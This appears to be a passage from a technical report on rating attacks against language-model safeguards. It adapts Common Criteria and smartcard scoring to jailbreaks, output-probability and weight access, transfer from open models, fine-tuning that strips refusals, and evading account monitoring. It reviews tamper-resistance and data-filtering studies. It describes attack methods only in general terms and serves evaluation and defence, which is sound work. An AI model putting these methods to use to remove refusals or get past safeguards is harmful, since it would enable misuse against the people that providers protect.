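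However, the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those monitored. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. The monitor also couldn't tell a distillation campaign from a customer using ten accounts to test the model. Attempts to get help with weapons should stand out more than distillation does, because their content is itself suspicious, but Khilar didn't test that.

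When Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, for example from payment details, comparing queries recovered at least 96% of the campaign's accounts. That result is probably optimistic, because it used detection thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider wouldn't know in advance. Still, it suggests that identity checks and query monitoring work better together than separately.

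Stolen accounts get around the identity check because the provider verified the account's owner, not the attacker. Each stolen account also gives the attacker a clean record and a separate allowance of flags. If the developer has published the model's weights, the limit no longer applies, and attackers can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

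## What the attacker can see: from chat access to model weights

An attacker who can see more of the system learns more from each query, so attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests needed far fewer queries when each reply revealed more.

### Six steps of access

An attacker with only chat access can send messages and read the replies. The provider writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, and chooses the *sampling* settings, which determine how random the choice of each token is. The attacker learns little beyond whether a message worked on that occasion.

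Many APIs let the customer write the system prompt and adjust the sampling settings. An attacker can then estimate a message's success rate by having a program send it a thousand times under fixed conditions and counting the successes. If the true rate is far below one in a thousand, the count will usually be zero.

Some APIs also report *output probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 50%, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million. An attacker who sees only the output text would need about a million attempts to see that sentence once. An attacker who sees the probabilities can notice that a new wording of the prompt has made the sentence ten times more likely, even though both wordings would produce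 only refusals in a thousand trials. An API that reports probabilities for only the few most likely tokens reveals much less.

The attacker may also know how the safeguards work: which classifiers screen the text, what the blocking threshold is, and how the developer trained the model to refuse. This knowledge helps them work out which part of the system stopped an attempt. It is hard to get from outside because people who see only inputs and outputs can't study the filters separately from the model (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

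An attacker can practise on a similar model with published weights as often as their hardware allows, and no provider sees the attempts. The results are useful only if that model behaves like the target.

An attacker who has the target's weights no longer needs a similar model to stand in for it. They can read the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can also calculate *gradients*, which estimate how much a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. A 100-token message to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about ten million possible single-token changes. Testing them all by query takes ten million queries, whereas one gradient calculation gives a rough estimate for all of them. The attacker can also change the weights and run the model without the provider's classifiers, logs and bans.

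### Knowing the design and having the weights

On the Common Criteria scale for knowledge of the product, the six steps would probably score like this:

| Step | What it adds | Common Criteria knowledge grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | whether a message worked once | public, 0 |
| API with control of system prompt and sampling | a success rate, by counting | public, 0 |
| Output probabilities | success rates too small to count | public, 0 |
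| Knowledge of classifiers and training | which safeguard stopped an attempt | public, 0, if published; sensitive, 7, if only one team knows |
| Similar open model | activations and gradients of a stand-in | public, 0 |
| The target's weights | exact activations and gradients, with no outside safeguards | public, 0, if published; critical, 11, if only a few people can reach them |

Four of the six steps always score 0, although an attacker with output probabilities can do far more than one with a chat window. The scale fits badly because it grades what the attacker knows, while most of these steps differ in what the attacker can run. An attacker who has read all the developer's design documents knows how it trained the model to refuse, but still needs the weights to calculate gradients. With the weights, the attacker could do so without the documents and without knowing what was in the training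 data.

Smartcard evaluators already rate how much the attacker has to know about the product. They separately rate whether the attack used *open samples* (chips prepared for testing) or samples whose secrets the attacker already knew. Both ratings are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An open model similar to the target is roughly equivalent to an open sample.

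A separate factor would also preserve some information. If an attack needs several kinds of knowledge, Common Criteria evaluators count only the highest-scoring one, so an attack that needs both a secret classifier threshold (7) and closely held weights (11) scores 11, the same as one that needs only the weights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

*Kerckhoffs's principle*, from nineteenth-century military cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design is hard to keep secret and expensive to replace, but the owner can change a key in seconds.

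Berghoff and colleagues apply the principle to AI. They observe that defences against hostile inputs may work while their workings are secret, but that an attacker who learns them can overcome the defences. They expect attackers to find out in most cases, so they advise evaluators to assume that as little as possible is secret and that the attacker knows at least the type of defence.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. The weights come closest, but they make a poor key because every server that runs the model needs a copy and replacing them means training a new model. A classifier is easier to replace, and the daily retraining in Clymer and colleagues' example is a little like changing a key.

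Common Criteria gives a product credit for secrecy, but the product can suddenly lose that credit. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) two weeks (2) and requires easy access (1), standard equipment (0) and details of a classifier that only one team knows (7). The attack scores 16, which is Moderate, so the product can still meet AVA_VAN.3. If a former employee publishes the details, the same attack scores 9, and the product fails every level.

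The original score was justified because an attacker without the details faced more work. But evaluators could report a second score without the knowledge points, so that buyers can see how much of the rating depends on the details staying secret.

### Is it really a ladder?

Access can be ranked on a single scale only if each level includes everything below it. In Casper and colleagues' list of evaluation techniques, *grey-box* access (a partial view of the internals, such as output probabilities) allows everything that black-box access does, and white-box access allows everything that grey-box access does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats the three levels as cumulative. Both sources put source code, documents and training data in a separate category, *outside-the-box* access.

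The chat window, the API, output probabilities and the weights can be ranked in that order, because someone with the weights can also choose the sampling settings and calculate the probabilities. The other two steps don't fit in this ranking, since an attacker can know how the classifiers work, or have a similar open model, without seeing any output probabilities. A thief who has copied only the main model's weights but still wants to use the hosted service, perhaps for its tools, has to get past classifiers they have never seen.

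The labels are also used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list fine-tuning on one's own data under grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals. A certificate should therefore list what the attacker can see instead of using these labels.

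Attackers may also gain more access than the provider sells them. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems built from several AI models, ranks attackers from those with only remote access to those who physically hold the machine. Weights can leak through software bugs or to someone who rents space on the same cloud hardware, and combining attacks can reduce the access each one requires. Charnock and colleagues add that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as its size. A claim about "attackers with API access" therefore depends on the security of the provider's servers as well as on what the API returns.

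### Practising on an open model

The usefulness of a stand-in depends on *transfer*, meaning that an attack prepared on one model also works on another. In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues, writing mainly about image recognition, thought that an attack prepared on a good stand-in was likely to work on the target, even if the two were different types of model.

Results for language models are much less consistent. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on open models don't transfer reliably to proprietary ones. In *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025), attacks prepared on two small open models succeeded between about 2% and 92% of the time against three older OpenAI models, on the more generous of two scores. One method, prepared on the same open model, succeeded about 2% of the time against GPT-4 and 87% against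 GPT-4o.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. They collected ten replies to each input from each of 20 open-weight models and had another model score the replies from 0 to 1. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close to one another.

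For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's average score on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models but varied widely for less similar ones. An attack that works strongly on a close relative of the target is therefore likely to work on the target too. The test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a hosted service, because all 20 models were open and were tested without external classifiers.

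They also made a stand-in more similar to its target without sending the target any harmful requests, and attacks then transferred better. This weakens the query limits described in the previous section, since a provider that counts flagged requests would probably notice nothing.

The best stand-in for a closed model may be an open model from the same developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) describes attacks on closed models that handle both images and text, prepared where possible on open models from the same company. These attacks succeeded more often than the baseline. A company that releases a small open model could therefore make its closed model easier to attack without changing it. An evaluator should try attacks prepared on the closest open relatives, and test again when a closer one appears.

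### When the weights don't help

An attacker with the weights can always ignore them and just send queries, so they should never do worse than an attacker without the weights, but in tests they sometimes do. The 2018 study that broke seven defences for image classifiers treats a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign. Some defences make the gradients useless without making the model much harder to fool, so attacks that follow the gradient fail while simpler ones succeed. Berghoff and colleagues note that people have also often applied white-box attacks incorrectly, and they ask for extra tests to catch this.

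UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers didn't use the weights. It shows that a well-funded attacker can make substantial progress with queries alone, although nobody ran a white-box attack on the same systems for comparison. An evaluator who has the weights still needs to run black-box attacks.

### What access an evaluator needs

Suppose a developer claims that no attacker in a given class can break its safeguards, and the class includes people who can see output probabilities. Some attacks depend on those probabilities. An evaluator with only a chat window can't try these attacks, and would get the same test results whether or not one of them works. To test the whole claim, the evaluator needs at least as much access as the attackers in that class, though access alone doesn't make a test good.

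Ideally, the evaluator has even more access than the attacker class. Evaluators have weeks while attackers may have years, and extra access can make up for some of the difference. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need fewer samples for the same precision when they can see output probabilities. But an attack that relied on the weights doesn't refute a claim about chat users until someone shows that a chat user could have managed it.

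Evaluators of high-security hardware more commonly get detailed design information, specially opened samples and the developer's help, according to the lecture slides *LV 07 implementation attacks* (Herbst, 2024). Common Criteria evaluators then count the knowledge each attack needs when they rate its difficulty, so their own access doesn't lower the product's score. AI evaluators could also work with extra access and account for it in this way.

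Access for AI evaluators has been much narrower. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a little documentation. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the mathbabe blog by a practising auditor of algorithms, replied that the paper was what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more limited argument that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access is therefore suitable for testing claims about chat users, but not claims about anyone who can see more.

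Two years later, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of evaluator access, to give substance to the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires:

| Level | Access to the model | Attackers it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | queries, the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and a switch for the classifiers | chat and most API users |
| AL2 | also output probabilities, classifier responses and fine-tuning | API users who see probabilities |
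| AL3 | also activations, gradients and the classifiers themselves | people with the weights |

The last column applies the rule above to their levels. Each level also gives evaluators information about the model and at least 20 working days, although outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. Even AL1 gives evaluators things ordinary customers don't have. But developers would reveal their filters' exact thresholds only at AL3, so at lower levels an evaluator who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would have to estimate them.

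Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access, so as of January 2026 there was apparently no outside evidence on how well a closed model's safeguards hold up against an attacker who has its weights.

Developers worry that evaluators could leak what they see. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run any calculation they like on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. This would satisfy the rule without handing over the model, though the evaluators' notes on the model's weaknesses would still need protection.

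### Published and stolen weights

When a model's weights are published, an attacker can study them and use their own copy for as long as they like. Knowledge of the model and access to it therefore both score 0, and the difficulty rating depends only on time, skill and equipment. Angell and colleagues recommend putting safeguards outside the model, in separate classifiers, but a developer can't make people run a classifier with their own copy. Published weights do make outside evaluation easier, because any evaluator can match the attacker's access without asking the developer.

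A closed model's rating against chat users assumes that the weights stay secret. If its developer protects the weights only against RAND's OC3 attackers, an OC4 team might steal them and bypass the chat safeguards. Against that team, the model is only as resistant as it would be with published weights. A developer therefore can't claim that its safeguards prevent misuse by a class of attackers that its weight security can't keep out.

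Other attackers benefit from stolen weights only if the thief shares them, and publishing them gives everyone the highest level of access at once. In a similar case, ENISA's smartcard guidance gives no points for the difficulty of repeating an attack if finding it exposed a master key shared by every card. Every copy of a model likewise has the same weights, and the developer can't recall stolen copies. The hosted service would still have its classifiers, but attackers could prepare their attacks on an exact copy of the model behind them.

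## What the attacker can change: fine-tuning rights

An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't have to get past its refusals, because training can remove them. A claim about an attacker class therefore has to state *fine-tuning rights* as well as the query budget and what the attacker can see. There are three grades:

| Fine-tuning right | What the attacker can change | What the provider still controls |
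|---|---|---|
| No training | only the input | the weights, the classifiers and the accounts |
| Training through a provider's service | the weights of a private version, by uploading examples | which examples it accepts, how it trains, whether it releases the result, and the classifiers and accounts |
| Training on one's own copy | anything | nothing |

### Training through a provider's service

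A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer queries that version without holding the weights. The provider can screen the examples before training. It can also add its own safety data during training or repair the model afterwards (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *TamperBench*). The last two defences require control of the training, so they don't help once the weights are public.

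Screening is limited in principle because a filter checks the content of the examples, while the danger is in what training on them does to the model. Hossain and colleagues note that customers can prepare data that passes a provider's moderation and still makes the model behave harmfully.

The same thing can happen by accident. *DataShield* (2026) reports tests on 10,000 examples from each of two public sets of ordinary instructions. The researchers removed the fifth of the examples most likely to weaken safety and trained on the rest. This helped, but in one case a Llama 3 model's compliance with the harmful requests in a test set still rose from 12.75% to 60%. A provider therefore has to test the trained model as well as the data.

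A cap on training examples can't limit attackers the way a cap on queries can. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. Ordinary customers need far more than ten, so a cap low enough to stop this attack would also block their fine-tuning.

The customer's fine-tuned version still runs on the provider's servers, where separate classifiers can screen inputs and outputs. A certificate for the original model wouldn't cover that version, because it is a different target of evaluation. The provider would need either a new evaluation for each customer or a claim that rests only on safeguards outside the model.

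Some developers may choose not to screen fine-tuning data at all. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can offer fine-tuning as a trial run before publishing the weights. Such a developer will usually want to leave the data unrestricted to see how people would misuse the model.

### Why training succeeds where queries fail

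Querying a model doesn't change it. If the model gives a particular harmful answer once in a billion attempts, an attacker with 100,000 attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. Better prompts raise that chance, but the attacker has to find them.

Each training step adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. If the examples show a model complying, the model being trained becomes more likely to comply. Once the probability of an answer reaches 90%, one query is usually enough to get it.

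Removing a model's refusals takes little training, and is much easier than teaching it biology, because developers usually add refusals at the end. A model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, the long first phase on a huge body of text, and safety training then teaches it not to use some of that knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as often a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

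Training can also add knowledge that the model never had, whereas an attacker limited to queries would have to supply that knowledge in the prompt. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes anti-refusal training from domain-specific capability training. Evaluators should do the same, because the two can take very different amounts of effort.

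### Units of training effort

Researchers report training effort in steps, examples, tokens, computing time or money. A *step* is one adjustment of the weights, based on a *batch* of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps, with 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens in each batch, for a total of 305 million tokens. Ten thousand steps on single sentences would be a far weaker attack, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of training effort.

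Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an attack costs about $100, a tenth of the budget of RAND's amateur attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their limit isn't very large, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. A bound in this range therefore does little to distinguish attackers by capability.

Data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with 24,453 documents from WMDP, a collection of training data and test questions about hazardous knowledge that cost over $200,000 to make. They infer that good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous data may be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much less effective an attack is with cheaper data, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether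 data is a bottleneck.

An attacker's machine learning skill should be graded separately from their knowledge of the subject. A good programmer can fine-tune a model without being able to tell a sound laboratory protocol from a useless one. In a master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) grades both, along with organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang proposes that developers write down this profile before testing a model they plan to publish, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. This would stop developers from choosing the profile after seeing the results.

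### Safeguards that training undoes

Researchers have tried to build refusals and other safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and presented it as the first to withstand the paper's own red-teaming. Qi and colleagues criticized such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). According to O'Brien and colleagues, the critique found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

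Defences generally seem to do worse in outside tests than in their developers' own tests. Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 300 steps of 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger.

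Che and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons. They applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which is training meant to erase a particular kind of knowledge, to the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The knowledge to be erased was biology with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added a published TAR model, for 65 models in all. They attacked each one in eleven ways, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activations.

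The models were tested on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70%. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, and the strongest input attack raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%. The strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

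The exception was TAR, which reached only 36%. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 for conversation quality against 0.78 for the original model, so it isn't much use to an attacker or anyone else.

These results also matter for models whose weights stay secret. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The same was true for 60 of the 65 when the comparison was with secret input attacks that UK AISI ran. If a model still can't answer after fine-tuning, prompts probably won't get the answer either. Che and colleagues compare testing a model with fine-tuning to testing a building under loads heavier than it will ever carry.

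The test is less informative about refusals, and is good evidence only when the attack fails. All eight refusal-trained models that Che and colleagues tested were vulnerable to tampering, so the test can't show which of two hosted models has the stronger refusals.

Hossain and colleagues later ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, five of which had published defences. They tried 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit matters because some models complied with everything after training but had lost much of their competence. For every model, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

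Defences against fine-tuning don't necessarily protect a model from other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models with such defences using methods that involve no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Evaluators of a published model therefore have to test it both with and without training.

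### Knowledge the model never had

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the pretraining data. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining total. In the last phase of training, the milder version kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

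*Deep Ignorance* also tested its models on WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the paper dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which left 868. On a harder version with 1,076 questions, where the model never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. They showed no visible loss of general ability.

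The filtered models withstood the 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on biology text substantially better than the others. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

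A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model anyway. That holds for looking up a fact, but probably less well for combining fifty papers.

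The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving them once the unfiltered one answered half of the standard questions correctly, and tested only knowledge, using multiple-choice questions. The result doesn't establish that filtering would hold in a model that reasons well and can use tools.

For gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, which had a full share of biology data, and found no clear difference in biology scores. Halving the data is much milder than removing every suspicious document, so the two results are compatible. A developer's statement that it "filtered the data" therefore means little until someone tests the model.

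Rathi and Radford (2026) later filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. They also found token filtering ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

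In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker, using the training settings that worked fastest, had to fine-tune on before each model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

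| Defence | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filter documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filter tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filter documents, then unlearn after pretraining | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filter documents and suppress during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression was the only defence here that forced the attacker to use many more tokens on larger models, and it did little damage to the model's other abilities. But two million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of what the developer used for pretraining.

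The table also seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models still resisted after 305 million tokens. Here, document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, about three of O'Brien and colleagues' training steps. The main difference is probably the endpoint. Glarou and Jaggi stop when a small model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, whereas O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer hard questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's own results, the largest suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, long after it had caught up on predicting text. A bound on training effort is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator specifies what the attacker is trying to reach.

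### A worst-case test before release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues meant to imitate an attacker who has strong machine-learning skills and infrastructure, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This description of an attacker class is unusually complete for a misuse study. The testers were probably more skilled than the attacker they described, since they used OpenAI's own training methods.

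Additional training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving its general ability. The team then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browser. The training made little difference to the model's hacking scores, which stayed below o3's. Without hints, every model scored zero on simulated networks. Several other methods each raised the hacking score by at most four percentage points.

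OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting the filtered biology documents back. An attacker with better data might do better. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. But as far as Casper and colleagues knew in 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release.

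### From behaviour to capability

A developer can promise that a hosted model will refuse certain requests from attackers in a stated class. The developer can no longer make that promise once attackers can train their own copy, because 16 training steps or a few dozen examples may be enough to undo the refusals. The developer can still claim a limit on what the model can do after a stated training effort.

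Let C(B) be the highest score on a capability test that any attacker with training budget B can get out of the model. The developer claims that C(B) is at most some value c. This has the same form as the bounds of Bellare and colleagues, where an attacker's advantage depends on their time and queries. OpenAI's study amounts to such a claim, with B at a few million dollars and a strong team, and c just under the High threshold.

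C(B) can only rise as B grows. With no training, it is the capability that the best prompts can elicit. With an enormous budget, the attacker could train a new model, and nothing the developer does to this one would matter. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so defences can only increase the work an attacker must do. A claim about C(B) is therefore useful only for budgets well below what training a new model would require.

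Testing can't prove the claim, because each attack gives only a lower bound on C(B). If the best attack tested reaches 40%, an untested one might reach 60%. Evaluators can allow for this by giving the red team a larger budget than B and by varying the training settings, as Hossain and colleagues did.

Tests also need to cover more than fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release. It also asks developers to consider the range of modified versions that others could make, including merges with other models. The test should let the model use documents and tools, since a model that lacks biology knowledge can still get it from documents.

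A provider that sells fine-tuning can promise how the trained model will behave as long as its classifiers stand between the model and the customer. It also needs a bound on the model's capability, to cover anything that gets past the classifiers.

The hardest choice is c. Wallace and colleagues gave weight to *marginal* risk, the amount a release adds to what people can already do with other models. On most biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they judged the added risk to be small. This reasoning is fair for one release, but if each developer uses the previous release as its baseline, a series of small increases can take open models past a threshold that nobody would have crossed with a single release. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

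## Time, skill and the sharing of attacks

The first person to break a product usually works much harder than anyone who copies the attack. Common Criteria's general rules give an attack a single score, without separating the two efforts. Evaluators of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports, separate them because a bank that relies on a certificate needs to know how hard an attack will be once someone has published the instructions.

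### Finding an attack and repeating it

Under ENISA's smartcard guidance, evaluators add a score for *identification*, the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds, to a score for *exploitation*, the work of repeating it on another copy of the product. They assume that the finder writes a script of step-by-step instructions and that a different attacker follows it. ENISA describes this as the worst case and notes that it doesn't always hold, since rival criminal gangs have little reason to share.

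Finding the exact moment and spot at which to disturb a chip may take weeks. If the finder shares a script that includes both, a second attacker can skip the search and may need less skill.

Evaluators award points for time like this:

| Time the attack takes | Points for finding it | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| under a day | 1 | 3 |
| under a week | 2 | 4 |
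| under a month | 3 | 6 |
| over a month | 5 | 8 |
| over four months | 6 | 10 |

The last row applies only when test results give a solid basis for extrapolating, because evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product. Three weeks spent repeating an attack count for twice as many points as three weeks spent finding it. This makes sense because an attack has to be found only once but repeated for every card.

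If an attack takes too long to be useful, evaluators call it "not practical" and treat the card as resisting it at the highest level. The time limit depends on how long the stolen key stays valid. If each card has its own key and the bank deactivates it within days of a reported loss, an attack that needs a week is useless. Even an attack that takes a year may be useful if the card holds a key that the whole system shares. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards.

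### Scoring one attack

Suppose an expert takes three weeks to work out how to make a card reveal its key by disturbing the chip with a laser. The expert uses up 20 cards and needs documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. A less skilled attacker then repeats the attack in an afternoon by following the expert's script.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
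|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | three weeks | 3 | an afternoon | 3 |
| Expertise | expert | 5 | proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | restricted documents | 2 | only the script | 0 |
| Access | 20 cards | 1 | one card | 0 |
| Equipment | specialised | 3 | specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 9 |

The attack scores 23. On the scale specific to smartcards, a score of 16 to 20 means that the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. A card that scores below 16 gets no rating. This card therefore resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic.

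The score can also fall over time. The time and expertise spent developing a new type of attack count only until a date that the certification body sets and the EU scheme harmonises. After that, evaluators count only the work of applying the technique to the card they are testing. If a proficient attacker can do that in a few days, the points for finding the attack fall from 14 to 10, and the total falls to 19. The unchanged card then resists only Basic attackers.

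The EU's certification group endorsed version 2 of the guidance in March 2025, but the European Commission had not yet adopted it when ENISA published it.

### A jailbreak as a script

A universal jailbreak is close to being a script, because it works for nearly any harmful request. Suppose experts in several fields spend more than a month finding one, and a novice then copies it in minutes on an ordinary computer. On the smartcard scale, finding it scores 5 points for time, 7 for expertise and 1 for equipment, and repeating it scores only 2, for equipment. The total is 15, which is too low for any rating. If the search took over four months, the total would be 16, the lowest score in the Basic band. The developer gets almost no credit under the smartcard rules for a jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to copy, unless the search also required guarded information or expensive equipment.

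That seems right for a jailbreak that someone posts online and too harsh for one that stays private. A person who wants help with a weapon has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, since the provider will try to block any it learns about. But other people do share them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that some of the jailbreaks that worked in its tests used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. An evaluator should therefore report the finding score, which describes an attacker who has to work alone, separately from the repeating score, which describes everyone else after a leak.

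Someone who copies a jailbreak may also get worse answers from the model. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, one jailbreak lowered its score from 74% to 49% and another lowered it to 32%. Some jailbreaks reduce performance much less than others, so an evaluator has to measure how well the jailbroken model performs as well as whether it stops refusing.

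### Patching instead of withdrawing a key

A provider that hosts a model can block a jailbreak once it knows about it, so how long a jailbreak stays useful depends on how quickly the provider does so. Suppose a novice needs help from the model for 60 days and the provider blocks each jailbreak after five days. The novice then needs 12 jailbreaks in a row. If an expert takes seven hours to find each one, that is 84 hours of expert work. If each takes 100 hours, the total is 1,200 hours.

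This calculation is too favourable to the provider if the attacker can ask every question on the first afternoon and save the answers. A fast patch helps most when the attacker has to keep returning to the model, for example to find out why an experiment failed.

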